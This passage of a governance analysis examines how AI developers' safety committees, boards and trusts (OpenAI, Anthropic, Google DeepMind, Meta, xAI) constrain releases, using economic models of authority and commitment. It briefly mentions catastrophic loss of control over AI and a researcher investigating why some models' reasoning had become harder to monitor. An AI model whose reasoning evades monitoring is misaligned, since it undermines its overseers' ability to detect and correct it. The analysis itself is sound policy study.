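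Gan models whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. The model covers one developer during a period of rapid progress, which starts when AI can do the developer's programming and ends when AI outperforms top human experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The developer gives 50 per cent of its computing power to capability research, 5 per cent to safety and 45 per cent to customers. A regulator wants to make a catastrophic loss of control less likely, but limits how much service customers lose and how late each new capability may arrive.

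Most of the results follow from how each use of computing power responds to a cut:

- Capability research speeds up with the square root of its computing power, so halving its share reduces its pace to 71 per cent. Because the total doubles every six months, this delays the end of the period by only 4.1 months.
- Half of the usual safety learning happens without any dedicated computing power, for instance by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share. If the share is *s*, learning runs at ½ + ½√(*s*/5%) times its usual rate, so doubling the share to 10 per cent speeds learning up by about a fifth.
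- The value that customers get also grows with the square root of the computing power that serves them. They lose little when the first chips go and more with each further cut.

In the main example, Gan allows customers to lose 11.5 per cent of the value they would otherwise get over the 18 months. If capability research keeps its share and the customers' share falls to *i*, their loss is 1 − √(*i*/45%). A loss of 11.5 per cent gives *i* = 35.2 per cent. Safety gets the difference, so its share nearly triples, from 5 to 14.8 per cent, but by the formula above, safety learning runs only about 36 per cent faster.

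The next chip for safety work could then come from either source. Taking it from capability research reduces the danger by 25 per cent more, because it gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives. But it also delays the better models customers are waiting for, and it takes longer for the research chips to become free to serve them.

Whether the delay is worth it depends on how many of those chips customers could use. If they could use all of them, taking computing power from customers now reduces danger by 0.084 on the model's scale for each unit of service lost, compared with 0.062 for taking it from capability research. If they could use none, finishing early is worth less, and capability research becomes the better source, at 0.111. The two sources are equally good when customers would end up with 63.5 per cent of all computing power.

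The initial division of computing power also matters. Once capability research takes more than about 64 per cent, it is the cheaper source of computing power for safety work, even if customers could use every chip it frees. Gan concludes that this applies to at least one frontier lab, whose accounts show that 73 per cent or more of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. This conclusion counts all those other uses as research, which is doubtful, since some may be idle capacity or ordinary internal use.

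In Gan's model, moving computing power from customers to safety work, with more of it moved early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. The starting figure of 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents the results as a conditional scenario rather than an estimate. If the starting figure is 25 per cent, the probability falls to 14 per cent. The model assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms the top experts, that the regulator can see and enforce the shares of computing power, and that safety work doesn't speed up capability research. It represents a rival only as a fixed 12-month deadline, so the rival can't respond by speeding up or slowing down.

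A company making the same choice for itself would weigh the losses differently. Gan counts the services that customers lose, not revenue or the company's lead over its rivals. A company desperate to stay ahead would rather take chips from customers than from research, because that keeps its next model on schedule, even where slowing research would be better for safety.

The model's result about timing is easier to apply. Safety knowledge gained early reduces all later danger, so a developer should devote a larger share of its computing power to safety at the start. OpenAI's 2023 pledge would have allowed it to leave most of this work until the fourth year.

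## Safety committees and their power to stop a release

OpenAI's Superalignment team could ask executives for chips but couldn't make them agree. Some developers have since created safety committees that can, at least on paper, make management delay a release. A committee's power depends on what its members know as well as what its charter allows.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior (such as a board of directors) and a subordinate (such as management) each try to find out which of several projects are worth doing. The superior learns all the facts with probability *E* and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate learns them with probability *e*.

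A superior who knows the facts chooses the project she prefers. One who doesn't know them approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because she would probably do worse by choosing for herself. The subordinate then has real authority without any formal authority. If the superior is a safety committee, management in effect decides with probability

(1 − *E*) × *e*.

Suppose a committee of part-time directors can form its own informed view of one launch in five (*E* = 0.2), and management always understands its own model (*e* = 1). Management then decides 80 per cent of launches, even though the committee has final authority over all of them. If the committee and management want the same thing 90 per cent of the time, the committee overrules management in 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent, of launches.

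In the model, management also has a reason to withhold information from the committee. Let *β* be the share of the benefit from its own preferred choice that management can expect when the committee chooses. Management gains from a better-informed committee only if *β* is greater than *e*. Since *β* can't exceed 1, a management that always knows the facts (*e* = 1) never gains by telling the committee more.

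The model treats *E* and *e* as separate efforts, but a real committee learns much of what it knows from management's briefings. Setting *e* = 1 also assumes that management always knows the facts, when a developer's tests can miss a danger. If management understood only 70 per cent of its launches, nobody would know the facts in 0.8 × 0.3, or 24 per cent, of cases. Nothing goes ahead in those cases in the model, but a company in a race might release anyway. The model also leaves out the possibility that committee members lose their seats for refusing a release.

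Most importantly, the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model approves proposals she doesn't understand only because she expects them to do more good than harm. Committee members who fear a catastrophe could refuse instead. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar exception in a footnote. If one of the projects would harm the superior, she can withhold approval until the subordinate gives her evidence that the proposed project isn't the harmful one. A committee that insists on such evidence has more real authority than the formula implies.

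### The parts of a committee's authority

A charter can give a committee "oversight" of releases and still leave open most of what determines its real authority. Seven details matter:

- Information: members who first see the test results the day before a launch can do little except approve it. Aghion and Tirole make this point about directors who wait for the finished annual report.
- Staff: a committee with its own experts can rerun a test or read the raw results. Otherwise it relies on people whose managers may want to launch.
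- Trigger: someone has to decide which launches the committee reviews. If management decides, it can call a new model a minor update.
- Default: a release may need the committee's approval, or it may go ahead unless the committee objects. In the second case, members have to notice a problem in time and take the blame for the delay.
- Independence: a committee is weaker if the chief executive, or a board that he dominates, can overrule or dismiss it.
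- Scope: power over releases alone doesn't let a committee stop a dangerous training run or keep employees from using a model.
- Publication: if the committee's decisions are secret, outsiders can't tell whether it uses its powers.

The default matters even if the committee can step in later. Aghion and Tirole use the term contingent delegation for an arrangement in which a subordinate starts a project without permission and a superior can stop it, but only at some loss to herself. She lets some bad projects continue because she would lose more by stopping them. A committee would have much more to lose by withdrawing a model that customers already use than by refusing to release it.

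### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Before OpenAI had a safety committee, its board claimed the power to block a release. In December 2023, a few weeks after the board dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman, OpenAI disclosed guidelines that let directors reverse management's decision to release a model, according to Firstpost's *Who's the boss?* (2023).

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. The four directors on it were Bret Taylor, who chaired it, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, so Altman would help review his own company's practices and then consider the recommendations as a director.

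However, this version of the committee was probably well informed, because five senior employees also sat on it, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and alignment science. All three heads left those posts within about six months.

In September 2024 the committee gained the formal power, "along with the full board", to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Company leadership would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. The committee also no longer included company insiders. Its four members were D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman and a new chair, Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman, who was still a member when OpenAI announced that Kolter would join, had left, seemingly because of concerns about conflicts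 of interest, according to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024).

A year later, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to a new corporate structure that would make it easier to raise money. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control of a for-profit public benefit corporation. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI accepted several terms about the committee:

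- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair can't be a director of the for-profit company. He can attend all of that company's board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require safeguards, or halt a release altogether, even if the model is below the risk thresholds at which the company's own rules would stop it.
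- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes similar terms. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel may have one of the most* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said the terms largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The main change is that OpenAI now has to answer to a public authority if it breaks the terms, and a California court can settle disputes about the memorandum. But the memorandum only requires that the attorney general be told of changes to the committee's powers, not that he consent to them, so the nonprofit's board may still be able to weaken the committee after telling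 him. KPBS (2025) reported that OpenAI didn't respond to a request for details about how it would protect the foundation's independence.

Paul Christiano, a technical expert, joined the committee in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would join the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but the OpenAI Foundation said he would be only a non-voting observer on the company's board. The committee now has five members if all four from November 2025 have stayed.

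Christiano is willing to criticise OpenAI publicly. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 per cent in the next year and 15 per cent in the next three. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make that risk acceptable. With him, the committee should understand more of the launches it reviews, but one director can't examine every model himself.

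The three versions of the committee compare as follows.

| Part | May 2024 | September 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Senior technical employees were members | Briefings from company leadership and regular technical reports | The chair also sees what the company's directors regularly see |
| Staff | Outside advisers, but no announced staff of its own | No announced staff of its own | No announced staff, but the nonprofit can call on company employees |
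| Trigger | "Critical" decisions | "Major" releases | Company actions on safety and security |
| Default | Release goes ahead | Release seems to go ahead unless someone objects | The approval right suggests that release has to wait |
| Independence | The full board decided, and Altman was a member | Altman left, and the full board shared the power to delay | The nonprofit's board can probably change the committee's powers after giving notice |
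| Scope | Recommendations on all projects | Oversight of development, and power to delay releases | Oversight of development, and power to require safeguards or halt releases |
| Publication | Recommendations that the board adopted | Recommendations, but no record of decisions on each model | No record of decisions on each model |

The least certain entry is the default, meaning what happens if the committee does not act. An approval right normally means that a release cannot go ahead without the committee's approval. But under the memorandum, this right is "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and Kolter described that practice to O'Brien as being able to "request delays", which could mean that a release goes ahead unless the committee objects. The contract between the nonprofit and the company should specify which default applies. OpenAI had to give the contract to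 the attorney general, but the memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to publish it.

Staffing is the clearest weakness. Nathan Calvin of Encode told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Under the memorandum, the nonprofit can request help from company employees, and its board has the final say on how much help it reasonably needs. That right is valuable, but those employees would be judging their own employer's models.

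The committee also depends on the quality of the company's own tests, so the reorganisation of the Preparedness team matters to its members. OpenAI disputes a Financial Times report that it disbanded the team in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Has it ever stopped anything?

As of early December 2026, no public account reports that the committee has blocked or delayed a model. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether it ever had, because its proceedings are confidential.

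OpenAI's decisions to hold back models in 2026 don't settle whether a safety committee can stop a release. When OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August, it told Axios that its own evaluations had prompted the company to act (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In September its head of safety systems explained why GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't good enough to release, but CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also attributed that decision to the company. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, called the decision "seemingly unilateral", though he was objecting to a private company making such decisions at all.

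The committee may have played a part in either case, since management could have consulted it or expected it to object. Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explained the company's procedure. A model has to pass one safety review to move from research to internal use, and another before release. The company's decisions at these stages "may be reviewed" with an internal Safety Advisory Group and "overseen" by the committee. The committee's oversight can therefore extend to training and internal use, but the word "may" leaves open which decisions reach it.

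The committee's approvals are just as hard to see. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* describes its authority over releases as final. 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a user's repost on the Chinese news site, adds that this authority covered GPT-6 Astra. If so, the committee let OpenAI release a model whose hacking abilities the company had said might be "critical". That may have been the right decision, since OpenAI limited those abilities before release, but the committee hasn't published its reasons. The same post reported that Kolter hadn't commented publicly on the year's security incidents.

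In October 2026, a week after OpenAI fired them from its safety and alignment teams, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the committee and two other bodies. They said in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI replied that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. Korbak had been investigating why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. A committee without its own staff needs to hear about problems like this, and it may not if employees are afraid, whoever is right about the firings.

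### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve the release of models above a certain level of capability. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India without first getting the board's approval.

The New York Times reported the test in June 2024, relying partly on Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. It later acknowledged that some small tests had used an early version of the model and that the safety board had approved them only afterwards.

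In her 2025 book *The Optimist*, the journalist Keach Hagey reports that OpenAI's directors learned of the lapse by chance, when an employee told one of them about it in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting where management hadn't mentioned it. Hagey also writes that Altman told directors the joint board had approved three new GPT-4 features, but when Helen Toner asked for the paperwork, she found that it had approved only one.

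On paper, a model above the threshold needed the joint board's approval, but Microsoft could start a test without it, and OpenAI's directors had no reliable way of finding out. The people running a small test in one country may also not have thought of it as a release. A committee can avoid this problem if the company's systems block outside access to a model until someone has recorded the committee's approval.

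### Councils at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other developers mostly rely on groups of their own executives and employees. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, a model that reaches a warning threshold requires a response plan, which internal bodies then review and approve. These bodies include the AGI Safety Council, led by company co-founder Shane Legg, and the Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the company's chief operating officer.

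Under Meta's framework of the same month, senior decision-makers would judge a model's risk using the work of internal and outside researchers. Under xAI's 2025 framework, individual employees called risk owners would deal with particular dangers.

People inside a company usually know more about its models than outside directors do, so these reviewers may have a higher *E* than OpenAI's committee. A technically strong council can also find problems early, when they are easy to fix. But its members work for the chief executive, who can normally overrule them. None of these frameworks gives an independent committee final authority over a release, and the companies don't publish a record of the models their reviewers have refused.

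### Can a committee work without using its veto?

A committee can influence releases without ever refusing one. Employees who expect a review will run the tests members are likely to ask about, fix what they can, and hold back a model they couldn't defend. If the committee asks for a delay and management agrees, there is no veto to report. OpenAI also said in 2024 that its committee would approve the framework that sets the company's launch criteria. GPT-6.1 Astra may therefore have failed a standard the committee had approved, even if the committee never discussed that model.

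This argument is plausible, but it works only if management expects the committee to notice a problem. Suppose management is tempted to submit an unsafe model. It gains *G* if the model gets through and loses *C* if the committee refuses it, and the committee detects the problem with probability *q*. Submitting the model pays if

(1 − *q*) × *G* > *q* × *C*.

If approval of an unsafe model is worth $300 million to management and a refusal costs it $100 million, the committee has to catch more than 75 per cent of unsafe models to deter management from submitting them. If it catches only 20 per cent, a refusal would have to cost more than $1.2 billion. So a poorly informed committee can't rely on the threat of a veto unless management already cares about safety, in which case the veto adds less.

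When both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, closer monitoring makes a subordinate behave better. But in Aghion and Tirole's model, where the subordinate has to search for good projects, closer supervision discourages him from searching. By analogy, a committee's threat of a veto may be good at making staff complete an agreed list of tests, but worse at encouraging them to look for dangers nobody has thought of, particularly if they expect bad news to stop a launch.

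A lack of vetoes is therefore only weak evidence against a committee. In the earlier example, a committee with *E* = 0.2 overrules management in 2 per cent of launches, so it has a 78 per cent chance of issuing no vetoes in twelve launches. A fully informed committee would overrule 10 per cent of launches and have a 28 per cent chance of issuing none. That chance is higher if management anticipates the committee's objections.

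Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI's safety committee has ever vetoed a release. Without revealing trade secrets, the committee could publish, perhaps six months after each launch, when it first saw the test results, what changes it asked for and whether management made them. A record of substantial changes made at its request would be much better evidence of real authority than a single well-publicised veto.

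## Boards, trusts and power over the chief executive

A safety committee can refuse a release only as long as the people who appoint its members tolerate refusals. A chief executive who can choose or replace those people can change who sits on an uncooperative committee. To judge a safety body's power, an outsider has to find out who can remove its members, who can remove those people, and so on up to someone nobody can remove.

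Directors can dismiss a chief executive, so it matters who chooses the directors. OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted someone other than profit-seeking shareholders to choose them. OpenAI gave that power to a nonprofit, and Anthropic gave most of it to a trust. OpenAI's arrangement has had one serious test.

### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 a nonprofit controlled the company that ran OpenAI's business. The nonprofit had no shareholders, so its directors chose their own successors. The six directors were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Any four could dismiss Altman. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

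On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company. Microsoft learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did. The directors gave the staff no examples of what Altman had done.

Some of the directors' reasons for firing Altman came out later. In October 2023, Altman had complained to Toner that her paper praising Anthropic's restraint could hurt OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner said in a 2024 podcast that he then lied to other directors to get her off the board. She also said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. His claim about the joint safety board's approval of GPT-4 features fits that description. Altman said he disagreed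 "significantly" with her account. In 2025, Sutskever testified that he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

Within a day of Altman's dismissal, investors and staff wanted him back. OpenAI's employees had been about to sell some of their shares at an $86 billion valuation, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. On Monday, Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman and offered jobs to their colleagues. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it, as did Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive on Friday and replaced on Sunday. Dario Amodei rejected a proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025).

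Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

### What the crisis proves

The nonprofit had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no court or investor overturned the decision. The directors reversed it themselves because they couldn't run OpenAI without its staff.

Suppose the directors thought that keeping Altman out would prevent an amount of harm *H*. Let *p* be the probability that the staff would carry out their threat, and *L* the damage to OpenAI's mission if they did. Holding firm made sense only if

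*H* > *p* × *L*.

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave more believable, because they could now go without losing their income. They would also have kept building much the same technology at a company the nonprofit didn't control, so even a director who cared only about safety had a reason to give in. Toner reportedly told executives during the crisis that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. She might have been right if the work had ended with OpenAI, but its staff would probably have continued it at Microsoft.

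The board wasn't trying to stop a dangerous release when it dismissed Altman, so the crisis doesn't show that a board can't stop one. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. Altman rejoined the board that month. OpenAI never published the full report.

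Candour still matters for safety, since directors can't restrain a chief executive who controls what they know. But without evidence, the board's claim that its chief executive had misled it was hard to explain to 770 employees. Evidence that a model had failed specific safety tests might have won some of them over. The board had also failed to line up a successor the staff would accept or reach an agreement with Microsoft. A better-prepared board with a documented safety reason might have lasted longer than five days, though it would have faced the same investors and share sale.

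### The OpenAI Foundation

Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can remove them at any time. In theory, the Foundation could replace the whole board and have the new directors dismiss Altman.

When the restructuring took effect, every member of the Foundation's board except Zico Kolter, the head of its safety committee, also sat on the company's board, including Altman. If the Foundation's directors removed the company's board, they would mostly be removing themselves. Delaware's attorney general required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who weren't on the company's board. Christiano, who is only an observer on the company's board, appears to be the second, after Kolter.

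The Foundation also received about 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion, to pay for its charitable work. If dismissing the chief executive had halved the company's value, the Foundation would have lost about $65 billion. Its directors could argue in good faith that the money would do more for humanity than delaying a model would, and they could make the same argument every time they considered a dismissal.

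The terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware are the main new check on its board, because in 2023 the directors were accountable to almost nobody for bringing Altman back.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which it can use only to elect and remove certain directors. The share of the board the Trust elects was to grow in stages to a majority.

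The Trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. The trustees would have to elect directors willing to do so. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the prospectus also gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They could hold back a model, for example, only by choosing directors who would do it.

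The Trust has been slow to use its power to appoint directors. It chose Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024; Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder, in 2025; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, in April 2026. Kreps left in May 2026. There are no public reports of the Trust ever removing a director.

The trustees have changed often. Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains from the original five. Christiano, another of the five, has now served on the bodies meant to restrain both companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, joined in January 2026 as two founding trustees left, but was no longer listed by October. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists Shah's colleagues then as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central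 bank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty.

The trustees are experienced and independent-minded, but none of them made a career in AI alignment. thezvi concluded that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Such trustees may be good at noticing that a chief executive is misleading his board, but they would find it harder to tell whether a model's test results justify opposing him.

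A more basic objection is that others can change the Trust without its consent. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could do so, and described this as a failsafe for an experiment. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the listing, objected that Anthropic hadn't published the details or shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Some safeguard is reasonable, since trustees who answer to nobody could also go wrong. But if investors can abolish the Trust, it protects the mission only as long as too few of them agree to abolish it.

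### What the listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company now has five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
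| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On a few special matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

The first draft of the prospectus had no Class F founder shares and left control with the Trust, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The founders now elect the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose and decide almost everything else put to a stockholder vote. Each also owns ordinary shares that carry another 1.6 per cent of the votes, based on figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven vote together, they have about 61 per cent.

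Amodei shares control of the Class F share with the other six founders. Each has one vote on how to use it, so any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. If there is no majority, the share generally follows the Class A holders' vote. This makes it harder for one person to seize control than in most founder-led companies. But the seven have worked together for years, and two are siblings.

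The listing also seems to have changed who can overrule the Trust. thezvi reads the prospectus as giving that power to the founders and employees acting together, with employees voting through Class E. If so, outside investors can no longer abolish the Trust alone, which answers much of the earlier objection. But the power would then rest with the people the Trust is supposed to restrain. If the trustees replaced the directors to dismiss Amodei, and most founders and employees objected, the trustees could lose their own powers.

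OpenAI's staff had no vote in 2023 and got their way by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees might be able to use votes instead, which would at least keep the company intact. Their voting power depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so the most influential employees will have given up a lot of money. They may care more than most about the mission, though they may also trust Amodei more than they trust the trustees.

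Stockholders who together hold 2 per cent of a public benefit corporation's shares can also sue it under Delaware law for failing to balance profit against its other duties. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives Anthropic's valuation in May 2026 as $965 billion, which would have made 2 per cent worth about $19 billion. Such a suit would be hard to win, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision and have no personal interest in it.

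Nasdaq exempts companies under this kind of control from some of its independence rules. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

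The founders' control will end if fewer than three of the seven are in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row. Anthropic then takes back the Class F share after a further 450 days, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The Trust would keep its right to choose most of the directors, whose staggered three-year terms would slow a takeover. The Trust will therefore be strongest after the founders have left, although the dangerous decisions may come much sooner.

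### Companies with a controlling founder

Mark Zuckerberg had about 61 per cent of the votes at Meta in 2025 while owning roughly 13 per cent of the company. Meta could create a safety committee with a veto over releases, but it would last only as long as he supported it, because he can replace every director. Elon Musk has similar control of SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts such control with Anthropic's plan to spread power among seven people.

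At Google, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half the votes. The founders of DeepMind, Google's AI lab, spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give the lab more independence. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had turned them down.

Shareholders can't remove a controlling founder, so he can delay a product for safety even when they are impatient, but they also can't correct him if he is careless. Meta resisted shareholder activists' attempts for years to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims on the subject.

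Founder control is also common in the technology industry. According to figures Lichtenberg cites, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's Class F share is therefore weak evidence of concern for safety, since founders who cared only about keeping their jobs would have wanted one too. The Trust is better evidence, because few founders give outsiders the right to choose most of the board.

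### Do trusts hold under pressure?

The best argument for a trust is that it removes the usual way for investors to punish restraint. If Anthropic holds back a model and its shares fall by a third, no investor can buy up the stock and elect directors who will release the model. The trustees lose no money when the shares fall. They can also influence the chief executive without dismissing anyone, because the chief executive may later need the support of the directors they chose and so has a reason to listen to them.

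Similar bodies have kept control for a long time elsewhere. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds most of the votes at the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. In 2025, after the share price fell sharply, the company replaced its chief executive, with the foundation's support. The foundation then disagreed with the board over further changes, and the chair and six other directors left. So a controlling foundation can change the leadership of a very valuable company and make the change last. But this foundation acted to improve commercial results, and investors had little reason to resist.

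Dismissing a chief executive over safety would set the trustees against investors, suppliers and probably staff. The loss from a walkout, *L*, also grows with the company's success, since a more valuable company has more to lose and rivals will pay more for its people. Trustees are therefore least able to dismiss the chief executive when the company's models are most powerful. Toner and McCauley drew a similar lesson from their own experience, writing in The Economist in 2024 that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives.

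Anthropic's suppliers could apply that pressure without any votes, as Microsoft did in 2023. Google provides much of Anthropic's computing power and bought about $10 billion of its shares at the listing. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google has also agreed to provide up to another $10 billion in financing if Anthropic meets certain conditions. A trust that replaced the chief executive would immediately need Google's cooperation.

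The directors the trustees rely on may also have more at stake than the trustees do. Financial Express reported that Hastings holds 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offer price, and that a charitable fund he set up was interested in buying up to $300 million more. Hastings is rich enough that his holding is unlikely to decide his vote, but unlike the trustees, the people who would vote on dismissing Amodei can have a financial stake.

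Trustees could make a dismissal more likely to last by preparing for it. They could agree on a successor whom the researchers respect, and ask the company to negotiate supply contracts that stop its partners from hiring its staff during a dispute. They could also decide in advance what evidence to show employees on the first day. OpenAI's directors had done none of this when they dismissed Altman.

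## Safety commitments that a company can rewrite

Directors or trustees who want to hold back a dangerous model need a standard to point to. A safety framework can give them one, but the developer wrote the framework and can rewrite it.

A promise binds a company only while the company would lose more by breaking it than it would gain. When Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind, no model was near the dangerous levels, so it had almost nothing to gain by breaking the promise. By 2026, it could have lost billions of dollars and its place among the leading developers if it paused for long.

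The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem, known as time inconsistency, in 1977. Suppose a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't build dams to protect them. Once the houses are there, building the dams becomes the better choice. People foresee this, so they don't believe the announcement and build anyway.

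A promise to pause has the same weakness. It helps a company attract recruits and reassure regulators, and it gives staff a reason to finish safeguards in time. By the time the company has to pause, it has already had most of those benefits, and only the drawbacks of pausing are left.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly enough to risk catastrophe.

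Later versions loosened some commitments. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent measures. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, Anthropic excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the security standard it had to meet.

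Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unilateral promise to pause. Anthropic now commits to delay only if it believes both that it has a significant lead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The new version turned the old safeguard requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. The company itself promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with some outside review.

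Anthropic has since revised the policy, most recently in August. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei also promised to stop if Anthropic could no longer build AI safely, but thezvi objected that he didn't explain how he would know. The promise has no threshold, so outsiders couldn't show that he had broken it. thezvi also noted that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with California's SB 53 that is separate from its best-known safety policy.

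### The case for dropping the pledge

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training models while its competitors raced ahead. Holden Karnofsky gave a longer defence. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0. Together, their argument has five premises:

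1. Rivals would not stop. Karnofsky thinks some companies just behind the leaders would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity.
2. A lone pause would therefore make the world less safe. In the words of version 3.0, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.
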